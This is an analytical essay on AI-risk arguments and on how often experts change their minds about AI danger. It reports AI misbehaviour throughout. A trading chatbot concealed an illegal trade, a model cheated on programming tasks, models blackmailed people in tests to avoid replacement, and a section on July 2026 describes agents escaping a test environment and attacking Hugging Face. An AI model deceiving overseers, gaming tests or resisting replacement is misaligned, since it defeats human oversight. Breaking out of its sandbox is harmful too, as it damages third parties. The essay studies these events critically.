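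Pope makes a similar point about ice cream. Yudkowsky argues that evolution "trained" people to reproduce, yet they ended up wanting ice cream, so AI systems will also end up with goals that nobody intended. Pope replies that evolution shaped only the taste circuits, and that people come to crave ice cream only because they have eaten it and it triggered those circuits. He writes that the lesson for developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admits that this isn't easy, since developers often use a learned reward function and don't know exactly what it rewards.

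Turner also criticizes a counting argument for scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. The argument is that a great many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme and only a few are the intended ones, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

Turner responds with an argument of the same form that reaches a false conclusion. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers from 0 to 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums, so a network trained to add could compute any of 19,999^100,000,000 different functions. If it trains on 992 examples, almost every function that fits them gives wrong answers for the other pairs. Counting functions would therefore lead one to expect the network only to memorise the examples. In fact, networks can learn to add. Training favours some functions heavily over others, and counting the possible functions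 doesn't show which ones it favours.

Hubinger, who has used such arguments, agreed that counting functions doesn't work. He said he had meant to count settings of the network's connections, because training more easily finds a function that more settings produce. Turner doubts that anyone understands networks well enough to do that count. Turner seems to be right, but this only removes one reason to expect scheming, and someone could still think it likely for other reasons.

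Turner's claim about reward is also narrower than its title. In 2023 he added a note limiting it to one family of training methods. Systems such as AlphaGo, which searches through possible moves for the one most likely to win, come much closer to pursuing reward directly. Critics have also pointed out that Bostrom had other algorithms in mind, and that some people, such as those addicted to drugs, do organise their lives around their own reward circuits.

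Bengio's September 2026 essay on misbehaving agents probably gives the strongest reply. He agrees that rewards only adjust the network during training, but argues that afterwards the system "keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming", which is enough to predict what it will do. If the system finds a loophole in a test, training strengthens its tendency to search for loopholes, and that habit does much the same harm whether or not the system also wants reward.

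Turner's argument also gives developers a reason to worry. A system rewarded for helping people won't necessarily come to want to help them, just as a system rewarded for eating pizza won't necessarily come to want reward. His formula explains how training makes some behaviour more common, but not what the system will do in situations unlike its training.

### Did models learn human values from text?

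In 2019, when Bengio, Russell and LeCun debated AI risk on Facebook, nobody knew how to get an AI to understand human values. The most impressive systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, became superhuman at Go by playing millions of games against itself, which taught it nothing about people. But the systems that later became dominant learned first from human writing, which is full of praise, blame, promises and excuses. As Garriga-Alonso told Transformer, the resulting AI "understands human values fairly innately".

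Pope had given a general reason to expect this. He argues that developers could build only a small fraction of possible minds in the near future, because only a few learning methods work well and most training data comes from people. Yudkowsky often asks how one would get an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell without destroying the world. Pope answers that training instils a tendency roughly in proportion to the number of examples of it. There are many examples of people being helpful but none of people duplicating strawberries, so he says developers should first teach an AI to be helpful and then give it the strawberry task.

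That is sensible advice for tasks people can already do. But much of what people would want from a superhuman AI is like the strawberry task. Nobody has done it, so there are no examples to learn from.

Garriga-Alonso supports his case with experiments. In one, a chatbot played a stock trader who received an illegal tip while a colleague pressured it to make money. It made the trade and concealed it. The rate of such behaviour fell to almost 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to almost 100% when they encouraged it. He concludes that the model had been guessing what its bosses wanted, as an employee might. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity, and the proportion of lies fell from 25% to 5%.

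The trading experiment shows that the model understood its instructions and followed them. This is reassuring about accidents but worrying about misuse, because the same obedience produced the 100% result. Leike similarly admits in a footnote that it would be fairly easy to make an evil version of Claude that is just as capable.

An old objection to this argument is that a system can understand human values without caring about them, just as a swindler knows how honest people talk. Barnett concedes that GPT-4 might have predicted human morality without caring about it, but he finds it simpler to suppose that its good behaviour is genuine. That inference is reasonable when people can check a system's behaviour, but weaker when the system could gain by behaving differently.

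Other researchers disputed Garriga-Alonso's description of present models. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document and got invented ones, then more invented ones when he insisted on real quotations. Garriga-Alonso repeated the experiment and got a real quotation from elsewhere, with no warning that the model couldn't read the file. He conceded that this was "a bit of an update" and might be hard to train away. Another commenter cited Anthropic's own report that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time even when instructed to say that a task was impossible.

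These failures are compatible with a weaker version of the argument, that models have mostly decent values but careless habits. Hubinger accepts something close to this. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he writes that most current language models are "pretty well aligned" and that it would be a close call whether to trust the considered wishes of Claude 3 Opus or those of an average person.

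He worries about future models because human text, the source of the decent values, makes up less of a model's training as developers add more trial-and-error training on long tasks. If acquiring money, computing power or influence helps a system do a task, this training strengthens the habit of acquiring them, whatever the system learned from text. Garriga-Alonso expects that overcoming the good start would take much more of this training than developers will ever do. Neither of them has a measurement of how much it would take.

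### Can developers learn from their failures?

Many early alignment researchers thought people would have only one chance to get alignment right, because the first AI capable of taking over would do so. Garriga-Alonso disagrees, and told Hubinger that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". Developers could learn from the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, just as engineers learn from a bridge that falls down. He thinks no single model will suddenly be powerful enough to take over, since new models are expensive, improve gradually during training, and have so far been only somewhat better than the ones before.

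Leike has the best evidence that this kind of correction works. His team has one AI set up a scenario, such as a request for help shopping on the dark web or an imminent shutdown, and try to get a second AI to misbehave. A third AI grades the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. Anthropic also added training data to stop models from doing things such as blackmailing people to avoid being replaced. In the tests, the rate of such behavior fell to "essentially 0" and stayed there.

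Leike thinks that test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement in the models' behaviour. To check this, his team removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested. The model became less aware of tests and also better behaved.

The optimists plan to repeat the process for more powerful AI. A trustworthy model helps developers train and check a slightly better one, which then helps with the next. Garriga-Alonso compares this to proof by induction, in which a mathematician shows that a statement is true of the first number and that whenever it is true of one number, it is true of the next.

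In mathematical induction, though, the step has to work every time. Suppose each model has a 99% chance of passing on good values to its successor, independently of the others, and nobody repairs a failure. The chance that the chain is intact is 0.99^10, or about 90%, after 10 generations and about 61% after 50. People would notice and repair some failures, so the plan depends heavily on how many they notice.

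Hubinger's main objection is that people may not notice some failures. A badly aligned model doesn't have to be able to take over the world itself. If developers use it to help build its successor, it can try to pass its goals on to that more capable system and leave the rest to it. It might also sabotage safety research by reversing the sign of a result. Independently of his point about sabotage, Hubinger thinks the gap between successive models is growing because progress is exponential. Another researcher replied that this depends on how progress is measured. The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, but scores based on benchmarks have risen in roughly a straight line.

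Researchers at OpenAI tested whether a chain of intermediate models could help weak models supervise stronger ones. A critic of Barnett pointed out that the chain helped on chess puzzles but not with the models that judge a chatbot's answers. Barnett's argument depends on answers being easier to check than to produce. That is usually true of chess puzzles, but less often of questions such as whether a research plan is good.

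Leike accepts much of this. He says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once they can't, they will have to rely on a score that they can't check by reading the output. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks that have no clear right answer and made little progress. He therefore aims to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do the rest, which is easier than aligning a superintelligence.

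A reader of Leike's post objected that AI researchers copied from one model would all make the same mistakes. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, and copies of one model would provide little of this correction. The ease of copying that Hinton described is therefore a disadvantage in research, and Leike's post contains no answer to this objection.

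In *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* (2026), the author basically trusts current models, but mostly because they couldn't seize power if they tried. AI became very useful before it became very dangerous, which many early theorists had doubted was possible. This makes using AI for safety research more promising, but gives no assurance that later systems will be safe. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) describes models as becoming more aligned, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes.

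Leike and Hubinger work for the same company, and Leike commented on a draft of Hubinger's essay. They agree that present models behave fairly well and that nobody has solved alignment for superhuman ones, but they disagree about how likely the current approach is to solve it. Even a solvable problem may not be solved in time, and Bengio is likewise confident of a technical path but still alarmed. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, has written that the risk depends greatly on how hard people try. He thinks existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

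### The agents that escaped in 2026

An incident in July 2026 tested the optimists' arguments harder than simulated blackmail had. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, describes how the models instead broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. The damage was limited. Two independent groups, Redwood Research and METR, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack, seeking the answers to the test.

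Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside systems without permission. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models in three of these incidents had reached the internet because of a mistake in another company's test environment. The UK's AI Security Institute reported further unauthorised actions by a Claude model that it had deliberately given internet access. All these models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. In May, METR had already documented 44 incidents at four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions and in some cases tried to hide it, according to The Decoder.

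The incidents most undermine the claim that models simply get better at doing what developers intend. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack another company, and the models had presumably been trained on as much text as any others about why breaking in is wrong. Garriga-Alonso could reply, perhaps correctly, that the agents were trying too hard to do well on the test and were not seeking power over anyone. But in his 2025 post he treated the absence of takeover plans in models' reasoning as a reason for calm, and these agents broke into another company's systems without needing such a plan.

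The result is mixed for Turner. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the attack in *The Hugging Face Incident* a "textbook-perfect" example of AI pursuing success at a task in unintended ways. Stealing the answers to a test resembles choosing reward without pizza, but it doesn't refute Turner's account of how training works, because a habit of getting the answer by any available means would look the same from outside. His argument also excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own, and he already worried about agents with large tasks. He was right to worry about them, but his reassurance applies to a kind of AI that is no longer the most worrying.

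The third argument, that developers can correct failures, did better in one way, because the failure was visible and survivable. OpenAI shut down the experimental model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had paused training. A world with warnings like this is safer than one in which no one can recover from the first failure. But OpenAI had missed several chances to notice the problem. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that one of the company's teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May.

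Anthropic was also slow to find one of its four incidents, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and took place in January 2026. That month, Leike wrote that blackmail and similar behaviour had almost vanished from the company's tests. Anthropic missed the incident when it searched some 141,000 transcripts in July, then found it in August while collecting material for METR. Leike had measured a different kind of misbehaviour, so the incident doesn't contradict his results. But it shows that a model can do well on an audit and still behave badly in situations the audit doesn't cover, and that developers may take seven months to find out.

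Mild first failures are some evidence against the theory that the first failure will be fatal, but they are poor evidence about stronger systems. The July agents may have done little damage simply because they were only trying to get test answers. The economist Tyler Cowen took some comfort from how little harm they did. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander compares this to deciding that a hurricane isn't so bad because its first cloud brought only light rain. The comparison is a little unfair, since people know from experience that hurricanes get worse towards the middle but have no such experience with AI.

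None of the optimists' main statements takes these events into account. Turner's essay is from 2024, and Barnett's summary is older than the agents. Leike's post came out six months before the attack, and Dalrymple gave his interview before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Dalrymple said in the interview that two recent Claude models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, were steps in the wrong direction, but he kept his estimate below 5%. Garriga-Alonso has shown the most doubt. In an undated edit to a copy of his post, he called his footnote defending insider trading naive and said the rest of the post might be too.

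## How often do well-informed people change their minds about AI risk?

Hinton's and Bengio's views on AI risk became famous because both men changed their minds. Few journalists profile a researcher whose views stayed the same from 2018 to 2026, unless she is as prominent as Yann LeCun. Because of this selection effect, even a long list of reversals can't show how common they are. Measuring that requires a group of informed people who were chosen before anyone knew who would change their mind, and whose opinions were recorded at least twice, but few such groups exist.

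### Two months of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things, had 22 people argue about AI risk for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together, with moderators, to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

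Eleven participants were sceptics and eleven were worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over a year or two, mostly in geopolitics. The worried participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute found them partly through Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The sceptics read essays on the case for concern, and most questioned specialists from organisations such as DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each tried to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours taking part, and the median worried participant spent 31.

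They were estimating the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined strictly as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left fewer than a million people or almost no economy.

| | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Median before | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median after | 20% | 0.12% |
| Range after | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |
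| Raised their estimate | 0 | 5 |
| Lowered their estimate | 6 | 4 |
| No real change | 5 | 2 (one only corrected a typing error) |

Nobody changed sides. The most worried sceptic finished at 2%, still below the least worried member of the other group.

The worried group's median fell by a fifth, but little of that drop came from the sceptics' arguments. The largest change in percentage points was by a worried participant who went from 60% to 30%, partly because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after GPT-4. Two others also cited the response of society or regulators. Another, who went from 65% to 55%, wasn't much more optimistic about AI but had put more weight on futures in which it takes over and people survive.

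One sceptic, who had put the risk at one in 100 million, saw about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that estimate, almost certainly upwards. Someone who expects to raise an estimate should raise it now, so the sceptic multiplied it by ten, and later by ten again. The resulting estimate, one in a million, is still too low to worry about.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the stalemate. At the end, each side could list the other's best arguments in roughly the other's own words. But restating an argument is only a modest test of understanding. Bengio could have restated Stuart Russell's argument in 2019, and he took more than three years to act on it.

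Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive doesn't explain much either. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Dividing the final medians by these figures gives a rough risk, if such AI arrives, of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried. The sceptics thought that killing everyone is hard, that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, and that long theoretical arguments are a poor basis for forecasts. The groups were much closer over a thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life miserable, and the worried participants giving 40%.

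The study probably understates how often well-informed people change their minds. The institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and people with more moderate views might change their minds more easily. The study also lasted only eight weeks.

### What would have moved them?

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", mostly questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers might change people's estimates. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated the probability of a yes and the probability of catastrophe if the answer were yes.

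One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. On average, knowing the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The effect is small partly because the median sceptic saw only a 1% chance of a yes, and anyone who puts a risk at 0.1% must think their estimate is unlikely to rise much.

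A yes would greatly change some individuals' estimates of the risk, but not always in the same direction. One sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.02% to 5%. One worried participant's would fall from 60% to 3%, because the participant reasoned that a dangerous AI clever enough to do these things would hide its abilities, so an AI that revealed them would probably be well aligned.

Each side also expected to learn a lot from its own peers. The worried group's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether at least three of five respected alignment researchers, among them Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, would halve their estimates of the risk. If so, the median worried participant would lower their own estimate to 6%. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more, in which case the median sceptic would raise their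 own estimate to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues think that people whose reasoning you trust have probably seen something surprising if they change their minds, so following them is mostly not conformity.

Two of the other questions already appear to have resolved as yes. One asked whether AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the worried participants 10%. In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The participants had said in 2023 that such a result would hardly change their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic's estimate was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it did not.

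The other question was whether developers would try to disable an expensive AI system after it sought power, for instance by hacking on its own initiative. OpenAI's shutdown of its experimental model after the attack on Hugging Face seems to fit, provided the model cost at least $10 million to develop. The sceptics had given this only a 5% chance, but they also said it would raise their median estimate to only 0.2%, which suggested that the events of summer 2026 would not convert them. However, they were predicting their own reactions, and a real break-in may be more persuasive than a hypothetical one.

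### The tournament and its results

The sceptics came from a larger contest that the institute held from June to October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the participants as superforecasters and experts on particular dangers. The organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Neither group persuaded the other much, and at the end the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

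Nobody can score those answers yet, but the tournament also asked about nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants and 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Overall, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

On AI, both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters expected less. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models actually reached on three standard tests:

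| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Other forecasters later underestimated AI progress too. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts were closer but still expected too little progress, as did Todd himself.

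These results give the superforecasters a reason to trust their instincts about AI less, but they don't refute the sceptical position. The sceptics of 2023 already expected powerful AI by 2100. They doubted only that it would kill everyone, and none of the three tests addressed that question.

### Surveys of different people

Much larger surveys exist, but they can't show how often individuals change their minds. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. In 2022, respondents as a group gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, but a year later that date was 13 years earlier, at 2047.

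Their answers about danger hardly changed. In 2022 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", as quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024). The median was also 5% in 2016 and 2023. The question is about the effect of advanced AI, not when it will arrive, so it comes close to measuring the risk conditional on its arrival.

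The 2022 and 2023 surveys sampled mostly different people, so their results do not show that researchers changed their minds about timelines and not about danger. The 2022 survey drew on authors from two conferences, and the 2023 survey drew on six publication venues.

The share of researchers who are worried can rise without anyone changing their mind. If 20 of a field's 100 researchers are worried, and another 100 join, of whom 60 are worried, the share doubles from 20% to 40%. The share can also stay the same while many people change their minds. If nobody joins, but 15 of the original 20 stop worrying and 15 of their colleagues start, a survey will find 20% both times, although 30 of the 100 researchers have switched. Similarly, a median that stays at 5% is consistent with nobody changing their mind and with many people doing so in both directions.

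The Forecasting Research Institute now avoids this problem by surveying the same panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public more than once. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 of the experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 with their answers in April or May 2026. They estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. Each person divided 100% probability among the levels, which gives an average rating.

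Over nine months, about a quarter of the participants moved by more than a level, with 15% rising and 11% falling. Most of this movement cancelled out in the averages, so the experts' mean rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

That quarter isn't a rate of reversal on AI risk. A person can come to think AI will matter more without finding it more dangerous; agriculture, for example, mattered a great deal but wasn't a catastrophe. Some of the movement is also noise, because some people asked to divide 100% among ten levels in August and again the following spring will give different answers without having changed their minds.

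The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed the same panel about danger. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. These answers are a useful baseline, but one set can't show whether the experts changed their minds.

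### Forecasters who keep revising

Some people publicly revise their views every few months. The best documented are the members of the AI Futures Project, whose April 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI taking over AI research. During 2025 their forecasts moved later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that codes better than a leading company's best engineers slipped to 2029, and Eli Lifland's to about 2032, according to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that worked on the original forecast.

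Their forecasts then reversed direction. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents were improving faster than expected. By November, METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published that month, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected that in 2027 a company would probably prefer automated researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI, barring a deliberate slowdown. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

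Others revised their forecasts in the same weeks. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several more, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Tadepalli (2026) had largely endorsed METR's findings but grew uneasy about the conclusions people were drawing from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, he argues that the findings are evidence about automating AI research, but don't settle whether automated research would quickly lead to superintelligence. Most people with long timelines doubt that automated research would have this effect, so the findings gave them little reason to change their minds.

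These forecasters clearly aren't entrenched about dates, since some have moved in both directions within two years. But over a long period, the date may be a minor part of a view of AI risk. The worried group in the 2023 study gave an 88% chance of powerful AI by 2100. If they became certain of it and kept their conditional risk, their total would go from

0.88 × 23% ≈ 20% to 1.00 × 23% = 23%

The same news would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to about 0.13%. A shorter timeline can't much change the estimates of people who already expected powerful AI to arrive.

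It can have a larger effect if faster progress makes AI more dangerous, as the expert panel's estimates of 2% and 10% suggest. Those estimates differ partly because faster progress gives society less time to adapt, and presumably also because powerful AI is less likely to arrive at all after a slow start.

Christiano's case is different because he spoke about danger as well as timelines. According to Mowshowitz, he now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. He is one of the five researchers who would have reassured the worried group in 2023 by becoming more optimistic, but he doesn't seem to have halved his estimate of the risk.

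Frequent forecasters are also an unusual sample because they publish their numbers, expect readers to check them, and earn respect for revising them. Their habits are weak evidence of how often a professor who gave one interview in 2018 changes views.

### When scientists disown their own findings

Psychology offers a comparison. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) reports on the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to submit statements about their own published findings that they no longer believed. They had to attribute their doubts to a problem with the method or theory and take responsibility for it, so a failed replication by somebody else wasn't enough.

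Almost everybody welcomed the idea, but Rohrer wrote in Social Science Space that the team collected only 13 statements in more than a year, despite repeated appeals. In more than half of the statements, researchers admitted to some form of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

The team also ran an anonymous survey of just over 300 researchers from several fields. About 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings, but fewer than a fifth of these said that their doubts were on the public record in any form. Multiplying the two gives

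0.44 × 0.20 ≈ 9%

as a rough upper limit on the share of all respondents who had both lost confidence and let it be known. The true population share could differ a good deal, because researchers who care about such problems were probably more likely to answer.

Giving up one finding is much easier than giving up the view that your field is good for the world, because a psychologist with fifty papers can disown one and keep the rest. The 44% also covers whole careers, not a single year. The ratio of private to public doubt is more useful here because it suggests that counting public statements could miss four out of five changes of mind. That ratio may be different for AI risk, where a researcher who reverses position can gain a large audience or lose a job.

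### A rough base rate

None of these studies measures the rate of reversal on AI risk directly, but together they rule some answers out.

In the 2023 collaboration, none of the 22 participants changed sides. That doesn't mean the true rate was zero. If each had had a 13% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the probability that nobody would is

0.87^22 ≈ 5%

so any rate up to about 13% in two months is reasonably compatible with the result. A looser standard would count the participant who went from 60% to 30%. That makes one in 22, or 4.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 23%. It would be wrong to multiply these figures by six to get a yearly rate, because changes of mind cluster around events such as the release of GPT-4 or METR's report in November 2026.

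The expert panel suggests an upper limit on how many informed people sharply revise how dangerous they think AI is. If about a quarter noticeably change their answer to a question about AI's importance within nine months, and part of that change is noise, the share who make a large change on danger should be lower in most years.

Public reversals must be much rarer. Even if 50 of the 2,778 researchers who answered the 2023 survey had publicly reversed their views since 2022, which is a generous assumption, that would be 1.8% over four years, or less than half a percent a year. Two of the three Turing laureates reversed, but three people are too few to estimate a rate from (the confidence interval runs from 9% to 99%), and the question only became interesting because those two reversed.

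A reasonable guess is that around 5% of well-informed people substantially change their view of AI risk in a typical year, and that fewer than 1% do so publicly. The first figure could easily be as low as 1% or as high as 20%. It is a judgement based on studies that each measured something slightly different, and the rate might be very different in a year with a shock.

Surveying the expert panel again could narrow the range considerably. Its members estimated the probability of catastrophe in May and June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before METR's report on Anthropic. If the institute asks the same people the same questions again, it will have the first good measurement of how many changed their estimates in response to those events, and in which direction.

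## Did long immersion delay these changes or make them possible?

If immersion in building neural networks entrenches people's views, the builders should have started to worry later than equally well-informed outsiders. They should also have waited until the evidence was plain to everyone, and later admitted that they had known the arguments for years. If immersion gives insight, they should have started to worry earlier than those outsiders, or for technical reasons.

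Someone with good reason to think AI is a century away will start worrying late, so a late change doesn't by itself show entrenchment. The most useful comparisons are therefore between people who faced the same evidence but had different amounts at stake.

### Warnings before 2023

Alan Turing worked out the theory of general-purpose computers before anyone had built one. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, he argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Hinton, who was a small child at the time, made an argument with the same outline about digital minds in 2023.

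According to *Mocking AI Panic*, Turing called the danger "remote" but not "astronomically remote" in a radio broadcast the same year, and said that such machines would almost certainly arrive within a millennium if they arrived at all.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), based his warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) on existing draughts-playing machines that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He concluded that a machine can overcome some of its designers' limitations, and can act so fast that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". To illustrate a badly chosen goal, he described a machine that runs a bottle factory for maximum output until the unsold bottles bankrupt the owner. Stuart Russell's argument about fixed objectives,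 which Bengio read in 2019, is a more careful version of the same point.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, wrote in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person could design still smarter ones. He wanted people to build one soon because he thought human survival depended on it. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, Good suspected in 1998 that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival". He was in his eighties and changed his mind without seeing a chatbot. Hinton was therefore not the first eminent scientist to reverse his view of AI late in life.

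Nick Bostrom came from philosophy. According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom was a graduate student in 1996 when he joined an online group of enthusiasts for radical technologies, including superhuman AI. By 2003 he had published his example of a machine that destroys everything to make paper clips.

| | Field | Year of warning | When they expected advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Computing | 1951 | Within a millennium, if ever |
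| Wiener | Mathematics and cybernetics | 1960 | No date |
| Good | Statistics | 1965, but in favour of building it | Probably before 2000 |
| Bostrom | Philosophy | 2003 | Possibly within the lifetime of people alive in 2015 |
| Russell | AI, especially rational decision-making | 2013 | Probably within his children's lifetime |
| Hinton | Neural networks | 2023 | Perhaps 20 years, perhaps 5 |
| Bengio | Neural networks | 2023 | 5 to 20 years |
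| Hofstadter | Cognitive science | 2023 | Perhaps 5 years, perhaps 20, but he didn't know |

These dates seem to count against the insight hypothesis, since a philosopher gave the warning 20 years before the two most famous builders did. In *Human Compatible*, Russell recalls that in 2010 most people who thought superhuman AI might be a bad thing were outsiders.

But there are far more outsiders than AI researchers. If 1% of 100,000 well-informed outsiders and 5% of 5,000 AI researchers were worried, there would be 1,000 worried outsiders and 250 worried researchers. Four in five of the worried people would be outsiders, even though a researcher would be five times as likely to worry.

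Turing, Wiener and Good were also experts on the machines of their day. Wiener thought the public was complacent because it didn't understand how these machines worked and assumed that only what people had put into a machine could come out. His technical knowledge helped him see that a machine could surprise its maker. Turing also had little to lose by giving his warnings, because nobody was going to ask him to stop work over a danger that might be a thousand years away.

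Turing's example shows that a person can think advanced AI is very far off and still take the danger seriously. Hinton and Bengio also thought it was far off, but they treated that as a reason to set the danger aside.

### Stuart Russell changed ten years earlier

Russell is a useful test case because he has about as much invested in AI as anyone. More than 1,300 universities use the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. In the 1980s, as a new professor at Berkeley, he read David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*, in which a young critic asks a panel of famous theorists what follows if everyone agrees with them. Russell realized that one could ask the leaders of AI what would happen if they succeeded. The textbook's first edition, in 1995, ended with a section on that question but reached no firm conclusion.

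By 2013 he was convinced it might be the most important question facing humanity. That November he tried out his ideas on an audience of mostly retired people at an art gallery in south London. He asked them to imagine a message from a superior alien civilisation saying it would arrive in 30 to 50 years. He contrasted the pandemonium this would cause with the lack of response to the prospect of superhuman AI.

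The best evidence of Russell's reasons is in GiveWell's notes from three months later, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). He said the case for putting the question off was weaker than five to ten years earlier, because progress had sped up in many areas of AI and companies could earn billions from small improvements. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he added that researchers had gradually refined the arguments. The one he found most convincing was that people might build a machine that is extremely good at pursuing a goal that "isn't quite right".

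Two other possible causes came too late to explain Russell's talk. He was amazed by a DeepMind network that learned on its own to play Atari games, but DeepMind first described it in December 2013, a month after the talk. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, from which Russell took the paper-clip example he gave Quanta Magazine, came out in 2014. Bostrom had made the argument in earlier papers, though, so Russell may still have got it from him.

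Russell's worry was close to his speciality. Since the 1980s he had worked on rational decision-making, where an intelligent machine is one that chooses actions to achieve a given objective. Someone who designs such machines knows that they pursue exactly the objective they are given, including any mistakes in it. People who built neural networks in those years were mostly trying to get them to recognise anything at all, so if immersion gave Russell insight, it was immersion in a different part of AI.

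Stuart Russell's example suggests that people who love the field can still acknowledge its risks. His loyalty to it even gave him a reason to speak up. He told Martin Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* that a major failure of control would be the surest way to kill AI research, and compared it to what Chernobyl and Fukushima did to nuclear power. Still, he took 18 years to get from the open question in his textbook to a firm answer.

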